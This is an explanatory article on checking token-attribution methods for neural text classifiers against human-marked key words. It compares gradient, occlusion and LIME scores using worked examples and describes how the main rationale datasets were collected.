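# Checking token attributions for text classifiers against human-marked key words: what hit rates show

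## What does it mean to check an attribution against words that people marked?

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or spam or not spam for emails. A token attribution gives each word, or piece of a word, a score for how much it contributed to one such decision. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can check the scores just by looking at those numbers. Researchers therefore often ask people to mark the words that matter most for the label, then calculate a hit rate, which is how often the highest-scored words are among the marked ones.

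### How a classifier turns words into a decision

Developers usually train a classifier on texts that already have the correct labels. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's numbers until its outputs fit those labels. In a linear classifier, the simplest common design, these numbers are weights. The classifier multiplies each feature of the text by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

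z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the features are words, xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the text and wᵢ is that word's linear coefficient. A word is evidence for the class if its coefficient is positive and against it if the coefficient is negative. In a classifier for positive reviews, "awesome" would probably have a high positive coefficient and "abysmal" a very negative one.

The sum z is the raw class score, or logit. It can be any number at all, so the classifier passes it through the sigmoid function to get a probability between 0 and 1:

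p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The classifier assigns the class only when the probability is above 0.5.

A neural classifier ends in much the same way but starts differently. It takes tokens as input, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a language's vocabulary keeps growing as one collects more text, so any fixed list of words will eventually prove incomplete. Pieces can be combined to form words that were not in the training text. The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, learned so that similar words get similar lists. Jurafsky and Martin's sentiment classifier can therefore handle a word that was missing from the training reviews, provided the reviews contained others with similar meanings.

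Further layers of the network combine the embeddings into a single list of numbers, h(X), that represents the whole text X. Only then comes the linear step. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, write the raw score and the probability for a class k as

s(k, X) = wₖ · h(X) + bₖ

p(k | X) = exp(s(k, X)) / Σ exp(s(k′, X))

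where the sum in the second line runs over all the classes. The weights wₖ now belong to the entries of h(X), each of which may mix information from every word in the text. So there is no longer one coefficient per word to read off, and somebody who wants a score per word needs a separate method to produce it.

The two outputs can also lead to different word scores. A word may raise the probability of "electronics" by raising the raw score for electronics or lowering the raw score for medicine. An attribution of the probability combines these effects, while an attribution of the raw score for electronics includes only the first.

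### What an attribution is, and who wants one

Poerner and colleagues define an explanation method as a function that takes a text, a class and a position in the text, and returns a number. For the text "great food" and the class "positive", a method might give "great" a higher number than "food". The scores apply only to that text and class, so the same word can score high in one review and near zero in the next. Software often displays the scores as shading over the words, called a saliency map.

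People want such scores for several practical reasons. A website that removes a blog post as offensive may owe its author more than the bare decision, and Poerner and colleagues imagine a notice that lists the words the system flagged. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a developer who starts from a wrong prediction and looks for the misleading feature behind it, and a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Their main case is consumer credit. A US lender that turns down a loan application must by law send the applicant the principal reasons, and some researchers have proposed using attributions to write those notices. (The features there would be facts about the applicant more often than words, but the logic carries over.)

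In each of these cases, the user relies on the scores being right about the classifier, but different methods often give different scores. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) shows a language model predicting the word "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". Three attribution methods shade those seven words in three different ways, although the model and the prediction are the same. Users therefore need grounds for choosing a method, and one way to get them is to compare each method's scores with the words that human readers mark.

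### The steps of the check

The procedure has changed little since the late 2010s. In a recent example, *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) first trains three classifiers, one each for hate speech, film review sentiment and grammaticality. Each is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

Next, people mark words in the text. These are the human key words, which many papers call a rationale. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) used posts from two internet newsgroups, one on medicine and one on electronics. They recruited two physicians and two electrical engineers and told them to highlight the words without which a reader could not recognize the topic. The experts saw the text and the topic but no machine explanation. Mohseni and Ragan had the experts mark the words first because people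 who have seen a machine's highlights may be influenced by them, and because independent marks can be used to test any number of methods later.

The third step is to run the attribution methods on the same texts. Mihaila compares thirteen existing methods. People mark whole words, but BERT takes pieces of words as input, so Mihaila extends the mark on a word to all of its pieces.

Then one keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores, the top k. Mihaila sets k to the average length of the human selection in each dataset, which is 3 for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for grammaticality.

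The last step is to count hits. Poerner and colleagues, who used Mohseni and Ragan's newsgroup posts, set k = 1, so a method scores a hit when its top word is on the human list for that post. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of posts. Other studies use finer measures of the overlap between a method's top words and the human-marked words.

Both studies leave out the texts that the classifier got wrong. Poerner and colleagues excluded between 20% and 27% of 188 posts, depending on the network. This is understandable, because if the experts marked words that point to electronics and the classifier labeled the post as medicine, there is no reason to expect an attribution for "medicine" to match the marked words. But it means the check doesn't test how well attributions explain mistakes, which are often what a developer most wants explained.

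### A worked example

Suppose the review "The acting was dull but the ending moved me deeply" is labeled positive, and an annotator marks "moved" and "deeply" as the key words. Suppose also that a linear classifier has a bias of zero, treats each word as one token, and has the coefficients in the table below. The right-hand columns show what deleting each word does to the output.

| Word | Contribution to the logit | Annotator's mark | Logit without the word | Probability of "positive" without it |
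|---|---|---|---|---|
| ending | +1.5 | no | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| moved | +1.2 | yes | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| deeply | +0.8 | yes | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| dull | −2.0 | no | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| each of the other six | 0 | no | 1.5 | 0.82 |

With all ten words in place, the contributions add up to 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.82. The classifier correctly labels the review positive.

With k = 1, the check considers only the top token, "ending". The annotator did not mark it, so the attribution scores a miss even though it is correct. This classifier only adds these numbers up, so the list of contributions is a complete and exact account of how it reached its output. The deletions confirm this. Without "ending", the probability falls to 0.50 and the review loses its positive label, but it keeps the label if only "moved" or only "deeply" is deleted.

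With k = 3 the verdict changes. The three highest signed scores belong to "ending", "moved" and "deeply", so the selection now contains both of the annotator's words. Neither the classifier nor the attribution has changed in the meantime. (Ranking by size and ignoring the sign would put "dull" first, which is a miss again at k = 1.)

A faulty method could score higher than the exact one here. If it reported "moved" as the top token, it would get a hit at k = 1 despite being wrong about the classifier.

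A linear classifier picks up whatever goes together with the label in its training texts. If it treats "ending" as praise, the reason could be that people who mention the ending of a film mostly liked it. Poerner and colleagues found what looks like a real case in the newsgroup data, where the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts to the electronics group. They reckon that a classifier trained on these posts will probably learn the name as a sign of electronics. One of their attribution methods marked "Kolstad" as relevant in such a post, and the human annotator did not, presumably because a surname has nothing to do with electronics. The check counts this disagreement against the method, though the method may well have been right about what the network used.

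### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They criticize many papers for confusing the two or not saying which one they evaluate. They also admit that the "reasoning process" of a large network is hard to define. The linear classifier above avoids this difficulty because it only computes a sum. Its attribution is perfectly faithful but, judged by the top token alone, not very plausible.

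The check against human key words measures plausibility directly. Computing a hit requires only the ranking of the tokens and the list of marked words, and the classifier only helps produce the ranking. One could take the ranking from a dictionary of emotional words, without running the classifier, and still get a hit for "moved".

Recent work mostly uses the terms this way. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, treats agreement with human annotations as plausibility and uses faithfulness for whether the selected tokens influence the prediction. Measuring plausibility by agreement departs slightly from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which is about whether people find an explanation convincing. Annotators in a hit-rate study are never asked that, because they don't see the attribution. Their marks seem a reasonable proxy for the judgement they would have given,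 but a reader might well accept "ending" as a sensible answer after failing to mark it. Mohseni and Ragan also describe the other design, in which people look at finished explanations and rate or correct them. That design is closer to the definition but introduces the bias that Mohseni and Ragan wanted to avoid.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, they say, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to relying on correct labels, because labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do, and a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. This second objection applies to dropping misclassified texts.

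A method can also be built almost entirely for plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a program that learns from human-written explanations to produce text that sounds like them, with no guarantee that the text describes the model. Mihaila's ExpNet, a small network, is a milder case because its input comes from the classifier. For each token, it receives 24 attention weights, which BERT uses to control how much information passes between that token and a special summary token. But ExpNet is trained to predict marked words, some marked by people and some by another language model, so it learns which attention patterns go with the words an annotator would choose.

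Mihaila calls agreement with human key words the more principled standard where the stakes are high, arguing in part that the usual tests of faithfulness delete words from a text and so give the classifier broken sentences unlike anything it was trained on. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make plausibility to people a substitute for faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's high-stakes example supports the opposite conclusion. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case of all.

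## How do attribution methods turn a classifier's behaviour into word scores?

Some attribution methods measure how steeply the classifier's output rises or falls as a token's embedding changes. Others alter the text and run the classifier again. Nearly all of them give the same scores on a simple enough classifier, but their scores differ when a network responds to words in combination. In the formulas below, s is the raw score for the class in question, n is the number of tokens and eₜ is the embedding of token t.

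### Scores from gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes. For each number in eₜ, the gradient gₜ contains the rate at which s would change if that number rose slightly and everything else in the text stayed the same. An embedding of 300 numbers has 300 slopes, so one still has to reduce them to a single score for the token. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list several ways in which earlier studies did this. If the slopes in gₜ are g₁, g₂ and so on up to the d-th, the main ones are

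L1 norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

L2 norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

mean = (g₁ + g₂ + …) / d

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which s can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every entry may move up or down by the same small amount. Neither norm can be negative, so neither distinguishes a word that supports the class from one that counts against it. The mean has a sign, but it only describes how s changes when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and that direction has no obvious meaning. The two norms can also rank tokens differently. A token with slopes (3, 0) scores higher than one with slopes (2, 2) under the L2 norm (3 against about 2.8) but lower under the L1 norm (3 against 4).

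All of these methods take little compute, because one forward pass through the network gives the output and one backward pass gives the slopes for every token.

A slope measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which is different from how much the feature contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that grow into a total capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But an investor who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. Each contribution is the slope multiplied by the amount invested.

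Gradient-times-input does the same for tokens:

eₜ · gₜ = the sum, over all entries of the embedding, of entry times slope

The result can be positive or negative. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that it estimates how much s would fall if the token's embedding were zero. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same all the way down to zero. Computing the result also takes one forward and one backward pass.

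Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, drops the assumption of a constant slope. One first chooses a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no information. For text this is often a row of all-zero embeddings. One then moves from the baseline to the real text in m equal steps, calculates the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the distance travelled:

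(eₜ − rₜ) · (average of gₜ over the m steps)

where rₜ is the baseline embedding at position t. With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between s for the text and s for the baseline. Sundararajan and his co-authors call this completeness, and it gives users a practical check, because a sum that is far off means that m is too small. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The method therefore costs tens or hundreds of times as much as a plain gradient.

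Two related methods, which also appear in comparisons with human key words, send the output score backward through the network layer by layer. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

share of unit i in unit j's score = aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which divides up the output's difference from a baseline instead of the output itself. LRP and DeepLIFT each take about as much computation as a gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP is equivalent to gradient-times-input if the network's only non-linear parts are ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged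 and turn negative ones into zero.

### Scores from changing the text

Occlusion is easier to describe:

score of t = s(X) − s(X without t)

Scoring every token this way takes one run of the classifier for the full text and one more for each token, so a review of 200 tokens needs 201 runs. The hard part is deciding what "without t" means. Some versions delete the token, which makes the words on either side of it adjacent. Others keep its position and fill it with a zero vector, the token for unknown words, or BERT's mask token, which replaced hidden words when Google first trained BERT. Poerner and colleagues also removed sequences of three or seven words at a time and gave each word the average effect of the sequences that contained it.

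Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, object that such edits leave sentences that nobody would write. Suppose a classifier treats ungrammatical text as a sign of a negative review, so it labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive and "It's a ." as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review could then change the output a lot, while deleting one from a negative review might change nothing, whether or not the word conveys anything about the film.

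Their alternative, OLM, fills the gap with words that a language model considers likely there:

score of t = p(X) − Σ q(v) · p(X with v in place of t)

where p is the probability of the class, the sum runs over possible replacements v, and q(v) is the probability that the language model gives to v in that context. In practice they drew 100 replacements per token from BERT. One of their examples is the negative snippet "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Only OLM and a variant of it gave "forced" a high score. That makes sense, because without "forced" the rest of the snippet is still plainly negative, while some of the replacements, such as "warm" and "beautiful", turned the prediction positive.

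However, if the context makes a word almost certain, OLM's language model will mostly put the same word back, so the word will score close to zero however much the classifier depends on it. In "a complete waste of time", for example, "waste" could score low for this reason. Harbecke and Alt themselves mention two other problems: the replacements may make no sense for the task, and even good language models sometimes produce ungrammatical text.

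LIME also removes words, but many at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from one text and make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of words missing. They run the classifier on every copy. Then they fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Let zₜ be 1 if a copy contains word t and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(z) be the classifier's output for that copy. LIME looks for the numbers a and v₁ to vₙ that minimize

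Σ π(z) · (f(z) − a − v₁z₁ − … − vₙzₙ)²

over all the copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are more similar to the original, and vₜ is the score of word t. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can have a score other than zero, so that people can take in the result. All the words beyond the limit tie at zero, which matters if one later wants a longer list of top words than the limit allows.

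"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, the words with high scores included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples came from the atheism group.

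LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on systems whose insides are hidden. Its running time depends mainly on the number of copies. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a fairly simple classifier on a laptop in under three seconds, while a large image network took about ten minutes. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists instability across runs as a documented weakness. Poerner and colleagues' version, LIMSSE, samples runs of one to six consecutive words, so networks sensitive to word order receive the words in their original sequence.

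### A classifier on which most methods agree

Consider a classifier that adds up the embeddings of all its tokens and applies a single list of weights w:

s = b + w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·eₙ

If one entry of eₜ rises by a small amount, s rises by that amount times the matching entry of w. So the gradient gₜ equals w for every token in every text.

The gradient norm is the length of w for every token, so it cannot rank them, and the "top token" depends on how the software breaks ties. Gradient-times-input gives token t a score of w·eₜ. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same score, because the gradient is w at every step and the average, also w, is multiplied by eₜ − 0. Deleting token t removes exactly one term, w·eₜ, from the sum.

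For example, suppose the text is "great food", w is (2, −1), and the embeddings are (0.9, 0.2) for "great" and (0.3, 0.5) for "food". All three methods then give "great" a score of 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6 and "food" a score of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. For both words, the L1 norm is 3 and the L2 norm is about 2.2.

LIME also recovers w·eₜ if it fits the raw score, treats each token as a separate word and doesn't limit the number of non-zero scores. The classifier's output is a linear function of which tokens are present, so the fitted model can match it exactly.

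| Method | Score of token t on this classifier | Work for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | length of w, the same for every token | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient-times-input | w·eₜ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | w·eₜ | usually 20 to 300 such pairs of passes |
| Occlusion by deletion or zero vector | w·eₜ | n + 1 forward passes |
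| Occlusion by mask token | w·eₜ − w·(embedding of the mask) | n + 1 forward passes |
| OLM, applied to s | w·eₜ − average of the same product for the replacements | up to 100n + 1 forward passes, plus the language model's work |
| LIME | w·eₜ | one forward pass per copy, often thousands |

Using the mask token shifts every score by the same constant, which does not change the ranking. With OLM, the amount subtracted varies between positions, so the ranking can change even in this case.

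Deleting a token and replacing its embedding with zeros give different scores if the classifier averages the embeddings instead of adding them. Replacing the embedding with zeros gives w·eₜ/n. Deleting the token also shortens the text, which increases the share of every other word, so the score is proportional to w·eₜ minus the average for the whole text. Deletion would therefore give a mildly positive word in a glowing review a negative score.

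Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion with zeros all give the same scores if the model is linear. They also trained a very shallow network on film reviews, and it behaved so nearly like a linear model that all these methods gave equivalent results, with each word contributing independently of its context.

### What happens when words interact

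Little of this agreement remains in larger networks. Harbecke and Alt compared the scores for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on three tasks. The average correlation between OLM and deletion was 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for grammaticality. The average correlation between OLM and gradient-times-input was close to zero on all three.

One cause is saturation, where more of the same evidence stops changing the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input, s = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises in step with x until both reach 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient-times-input are both zero, even though x raises the output from 0 to 1. Setting x to zero reveals this effect, and so does integrated gradients. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and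 0 for the second, so the average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

In a real network, some tokens may act mainly through saturated units, whose output barely changes when their input does, so an important token can score below an unimportant one. According to *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, which displays such scores, there is no simple way to tell whether a token with a gradient of zero is irrelevant or saturated.

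Occlusion avoids that particular trap but falls into another. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a positive label:

s = max(x₁, x₂)

Let both x₁ and x₂ be 1. Delete "superb" and s is still 1, thanks to "brilliant". Delete "brilliant" and s is still 1, thanks to "superb". Occlusion gives both words a score of zero, yet deleting them together would bring s down to 0. Reviewers often say the same thing several times, so this is probably a common situation in long reviews. (At an exact tie the gradient has no single value either.)

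If "superb" is slightly stronger, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, every method gives an answer, but the answers look very different.

| Method | "superb" | "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, all four possible copies weighted equally | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The gradient methods give all the credit to the stronger word, since only that word changes the output. LIME divides the credit between the two words because some of its copies of the text lack both. Giving more weight to copies close to the original, as LIME normally does, brings its scores closer to those from deletion.

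Each of these rows is calculated correctly. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, deleting either "superb" or "brilliant" alone leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 1. Scores that predicted every possible deletion would have to be 0 for each word and still add up to 1, which is impossible, because a single number per word can't represent the words' joint effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied can predict the effects of deletions of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

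Someone therefore has to choose which aspect of the joint effect to report, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the example s = min(x₁, x₂), where both features are necessary, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added, gives them ½ each. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

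### Choices that change the ranking

Even after settling on a method, the user has several decisions to make, and papers don't always report them.

One choice is whether to explain a class's raw score or its probability. With several classes, this can change the top word. Suppose there are only two classes, electronics and medicine. "Device" raises both raw scores by 2, and "circuit" raises only the electronics score, by 1. If words are scored by deleting them, "device" ranks first for the electronics raw score. For the electronics probability, "circuit" ranks first and "device" scores zero, because it raises both raw scores equally.

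With two classes and a single logit, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability matters less for the simple gradient methods. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which is the same for every token in the text, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change. Integrated gradients is an exception because p changes along the path from the baseline. Steps where p is near 0.5 get more weight, which can reorder the tokens, as Bastings and colleagues saw in their tests.

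Another decision is whether to rank words by signed or absolute score. In the film review from the previous section, "dull" comes last by signed score and first by absolute score. Putting it first was a miss because the annotator had marked only words that support the positive label, but it might be a hit if the annotator had marked every word that bears on the sentiment. The choice of output also affects the ranking. Deleting "dull" changes the probability less than deleting "ending" or "moved" does, so "dull" ranks third by absolute change in probability.

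Gradient norms are never negative, so they require no choice about how to treat the sign. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare the mean gradient, both norms, gradient-times-input and LIME on one sentence. All five mark "questionable" as highly significant, but only gradient-times-input and LIME show any word as negative. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" has the highest score in the sentence by the L2 norm, the lowest by gradient-times-input and LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. They note that a developer who suspected the classifier of relying on names wouldn't know whether these scores supported the suspicion.

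Integrated gradients and most forms of occlusion also need a stand-in for missing information. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, though they concede that a row of zeros is not a valid text. Others use the average embedding, the unknown-word token, the mask token or the padding token that fills up short texts. The choice affects the word scores even for "great food". If the stand-in would add 1.0 to the score, "great" drops from 1.6 to 0.6 and "food" from 0.1 to −0.9. The signed order stays the same, but "food" now ranks first by absolute size. In a nonlinear network, the signed order can change too.

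The last decision is how to combine the scores of a word's pieces. Suppose a classifier splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for the negative class, and that "dull" is a single token with a score of 1.0. "Unwatchable" ranks above "dull" if a word takes the score of its highest piece, 1.2, but below it if the scores are added, which gives 0.8.

Adding piece scores to get a word score is easy to justify when a method's scores sum to the output. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to combine token scores into sentence scores, both for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. Gradient norms don't sum to the output. In the summing classifier above, every piece has the same norm, so adding norms would score "unwatchable" three times as high as "dull" only because it has more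 pieces. LIME usually avoids this problem because it splits the text at spaces and punctuation, but its scores are then for different units from those of the gradient methods.

### Reading coefficients and borrowing them

If a classifier is linear, one can score each word exactly by reading its coefficient from the model and multiplying it by the word's count. Many linear text classifiers replace the count with a TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME is roughly correct for these classifiers, because its score for a word is the coefficient times the TF-IDF value, up to a constant and small errors.

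The other use is for a neural classifier that has no coefficients for words. The researcher trains a separate linear model on the same labeled texts and uses its coefficients as word scores. These scores show which words help the linear model predict the label. They may overlap heavily with the words the neural network responds to, since both models learned from the same data, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, a linear model trained on the newsgroup posts would probably give the surname "Kolstad" a positive coefficient for electronics, but that wouldn't show whether a particular neural network had also learned the name.

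Borrowed coefficients don't depend on the neural network, so retraining it to ignore "Kolstad" wouldn't change them. LIME also fits a linear model, but to the classifier's own outputs on copies of one text, so changing the classifier would normally change the scores.

The two models are especially likely to differ on words that always occur together. If "San" and "Francisco" appear only as a pair, a linear model can put all the weight on "San", all of it on "Francisco", or some on each, and its predictions on the training texts will be the same. The split depends on details of the training procedure.

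### Why exact weights can mislead

Coefficients read from the classifier itself are exact, but people can still misinterpret them. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear model may give a large weight to a feature that has no statistical connection with the label. They call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe first made this argument with other colleagues in 2014.

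In a made-up example, each positive review on a website contains the word "excellent" once, and negative reviews don't contain it. Half of the positive and half of the negative review pages also carry an advertisement with the words "excellent deals", and the classifier's input is the whole page.

| Page | Count of "excellent" | Count of "deals" | "excellent" minus "deals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, no advertisement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
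| Positive review, advertisement | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative review, no advertisement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative review, advertisement | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The count of "excellent" alone cannot separate the first row from the last. Subtracting the count of "deals" removes the advertisement's contribution and gives a perfect classifier, with coefficients of +1 for "excellent" and −1 for "deals". But "deals" appears on exactly half of the positive pages and half of the negative ones, so its negative coefficient does not mean that the word is typical of negative reviews.

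This doesn't require such a neat set-up. For two features measured on a standard scale, *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the weight of the second feature in a linear regression as

β₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂ · r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two features' correlations with the label and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If the second feature is unrelated to the label, r₂ is zero, but the weight is still −r₁₂ · r₁ / (1 − r₁₂²). It vanishes only if the features are uncorrelated or the first one is useless too. In the example, r₁ and r₁₂ are both about 0.71, and the formula gives −1.

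More elaborate attribution methods have the same problem. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. They argue that users cannot reliably tell from attributions whether a classifier relies on suitable evidence, since an expert who sees "deals" highlighted might reject a classifier that uses the word only to correct for the advertisement.

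Their proposed correction scores each feature separately by its covariance with the fitted model's output. That covariance is zero for the count of "deals", so the word scores zero. The corrected scores are a better guide than the coefficients to which words go with the label, but a worse guide to what the classifier computes. Deleting "deals" from a negative page with the advertisement raises the output from 0 to 1. If the advertiser changed the wording to "excellent offers", the classifier would start to label negative reviews as positive. A developer could foresee this from the coefficient of −1 but not from the corrected score of zero.

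## Where do human key words come from, and how far do people agree on them?

A hit rate depends as much on the list of marked words as on the attribution method. The lists in common use differ a lot because researchers recruited different people, gave them different instructions and often collected the marks for some purpose other than checking attributions.

### How the main collections were made

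Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko introduced one of the oldest collections, a set of film reviews, in 2007. They used the marks to train better classifiers, not to test attributions, and penalized a classifier when its weights disagreed with the marks. The reviews average about 774 words, and the marks are mostly short phrases. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), nobody told the annotators to find all the evidence.

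Mohseni and Ragan's newsgroup benchmark, by contrast, was designed to test explanations. Four experts marked 100 posts per topic, but the version that Poerner and colleagues used has only one word list per post, so we can't tell where a second expert would have disagreed.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Mohseni, Block and Ragan rebuilt the benchmark with ten annotators per text and added 200 film reviews to 200 newsgroup posts. The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and selected the words they found most representative of the topic or sentiment. The new version leaves out the post headers, where the surname "Kolstad" appeared in Poerner and colleagues' example.

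The workers seem to have worked quickly. They got $0.40 for a batch of twelve images or texts, which Mohseni and colleagues say came to about $10 an hour. At that rate, they spent about 12 seconds on each item on average. Texts may have taken longer than images, but 12 seconds is not enough to read a typical film review.

The largest collection is e-SNLI, with about 569,000 pairs of short sentences. Each pair has a label for whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Mechanical Turk workers highlighted the important words, then used them to write an explanation. Carton and colleagues count an average of 21.3 words per pair, 5.0 of them marked.

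The workers had to follow different rules for each label. For entailment, they had to mark at least one word in the first sentence, and for contradiction, at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the second sentence. So if a method's top word for a neutral pair is in the first sentence, it always counts as a miss, even if the annotator thought the word was important.

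*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts e-SNLI, the film reviews and five other datasets into one format, which many later comparisons use. The table gives figures for each dataset's validation set.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average length of a marked passage, in tokens | Share of the text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | how two sentences are related | 1.6 | 26% |
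| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive | 6.6 | 7% |
| CoS-E | which of five answers fits a common-sense question | 7.6 | 27% |
| MultiRC | whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 23 | 19% |
| FEVER | whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim | 28 | 22% |
| Evidence Inference | whether a medical trial found an effect | 40 | 1% |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes-or-no question | 107 | 7% |

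Hits are easier to score when the marked passages are longer. In e-SNLI, an annotator typically marked one or two words at a time. A marked passage of 107 tokens in BoolQ contains many words like "the" and "of", and a method that ranks one of them first would score a hit, although nobody would call it a key word.

Some human key words are derived from people's ratings rather than marked directly. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), people rated the sentiment of every phrase in short snippets from film reviews. Carton and colleagues turned these ratings into key words with an algorithm that keeps a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any of its parts. Other collections were made specifically to compare people with neural networks. *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, by Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, presents one of these, YELP-HAT, a large crowdsourced record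 of which parts of a text people focus on.

### Enough words, or all of them?

Annotators who are asked to justify a label can stop once they have marked enough words to make a convincing case, which DeYoung and colleagues call sufficient marking. In comprehensive marking, annotators have to continue to the end of the text and mark every relevant word. DeYoung and colleagues collected both kinds for some datasets.

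For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark everything relevant, which took about five minutes per review. The share of marked text rose from 7% to 19%. The counts in their paper work out to about eight marked passages per review, averaging 7 tokens, for the original annotators and about twelve, averaging 13 tokens, for the new ones. For the medical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The instruction to mark everything relevant may not explain the whole increase, because the annotators and some of the texts also differed.

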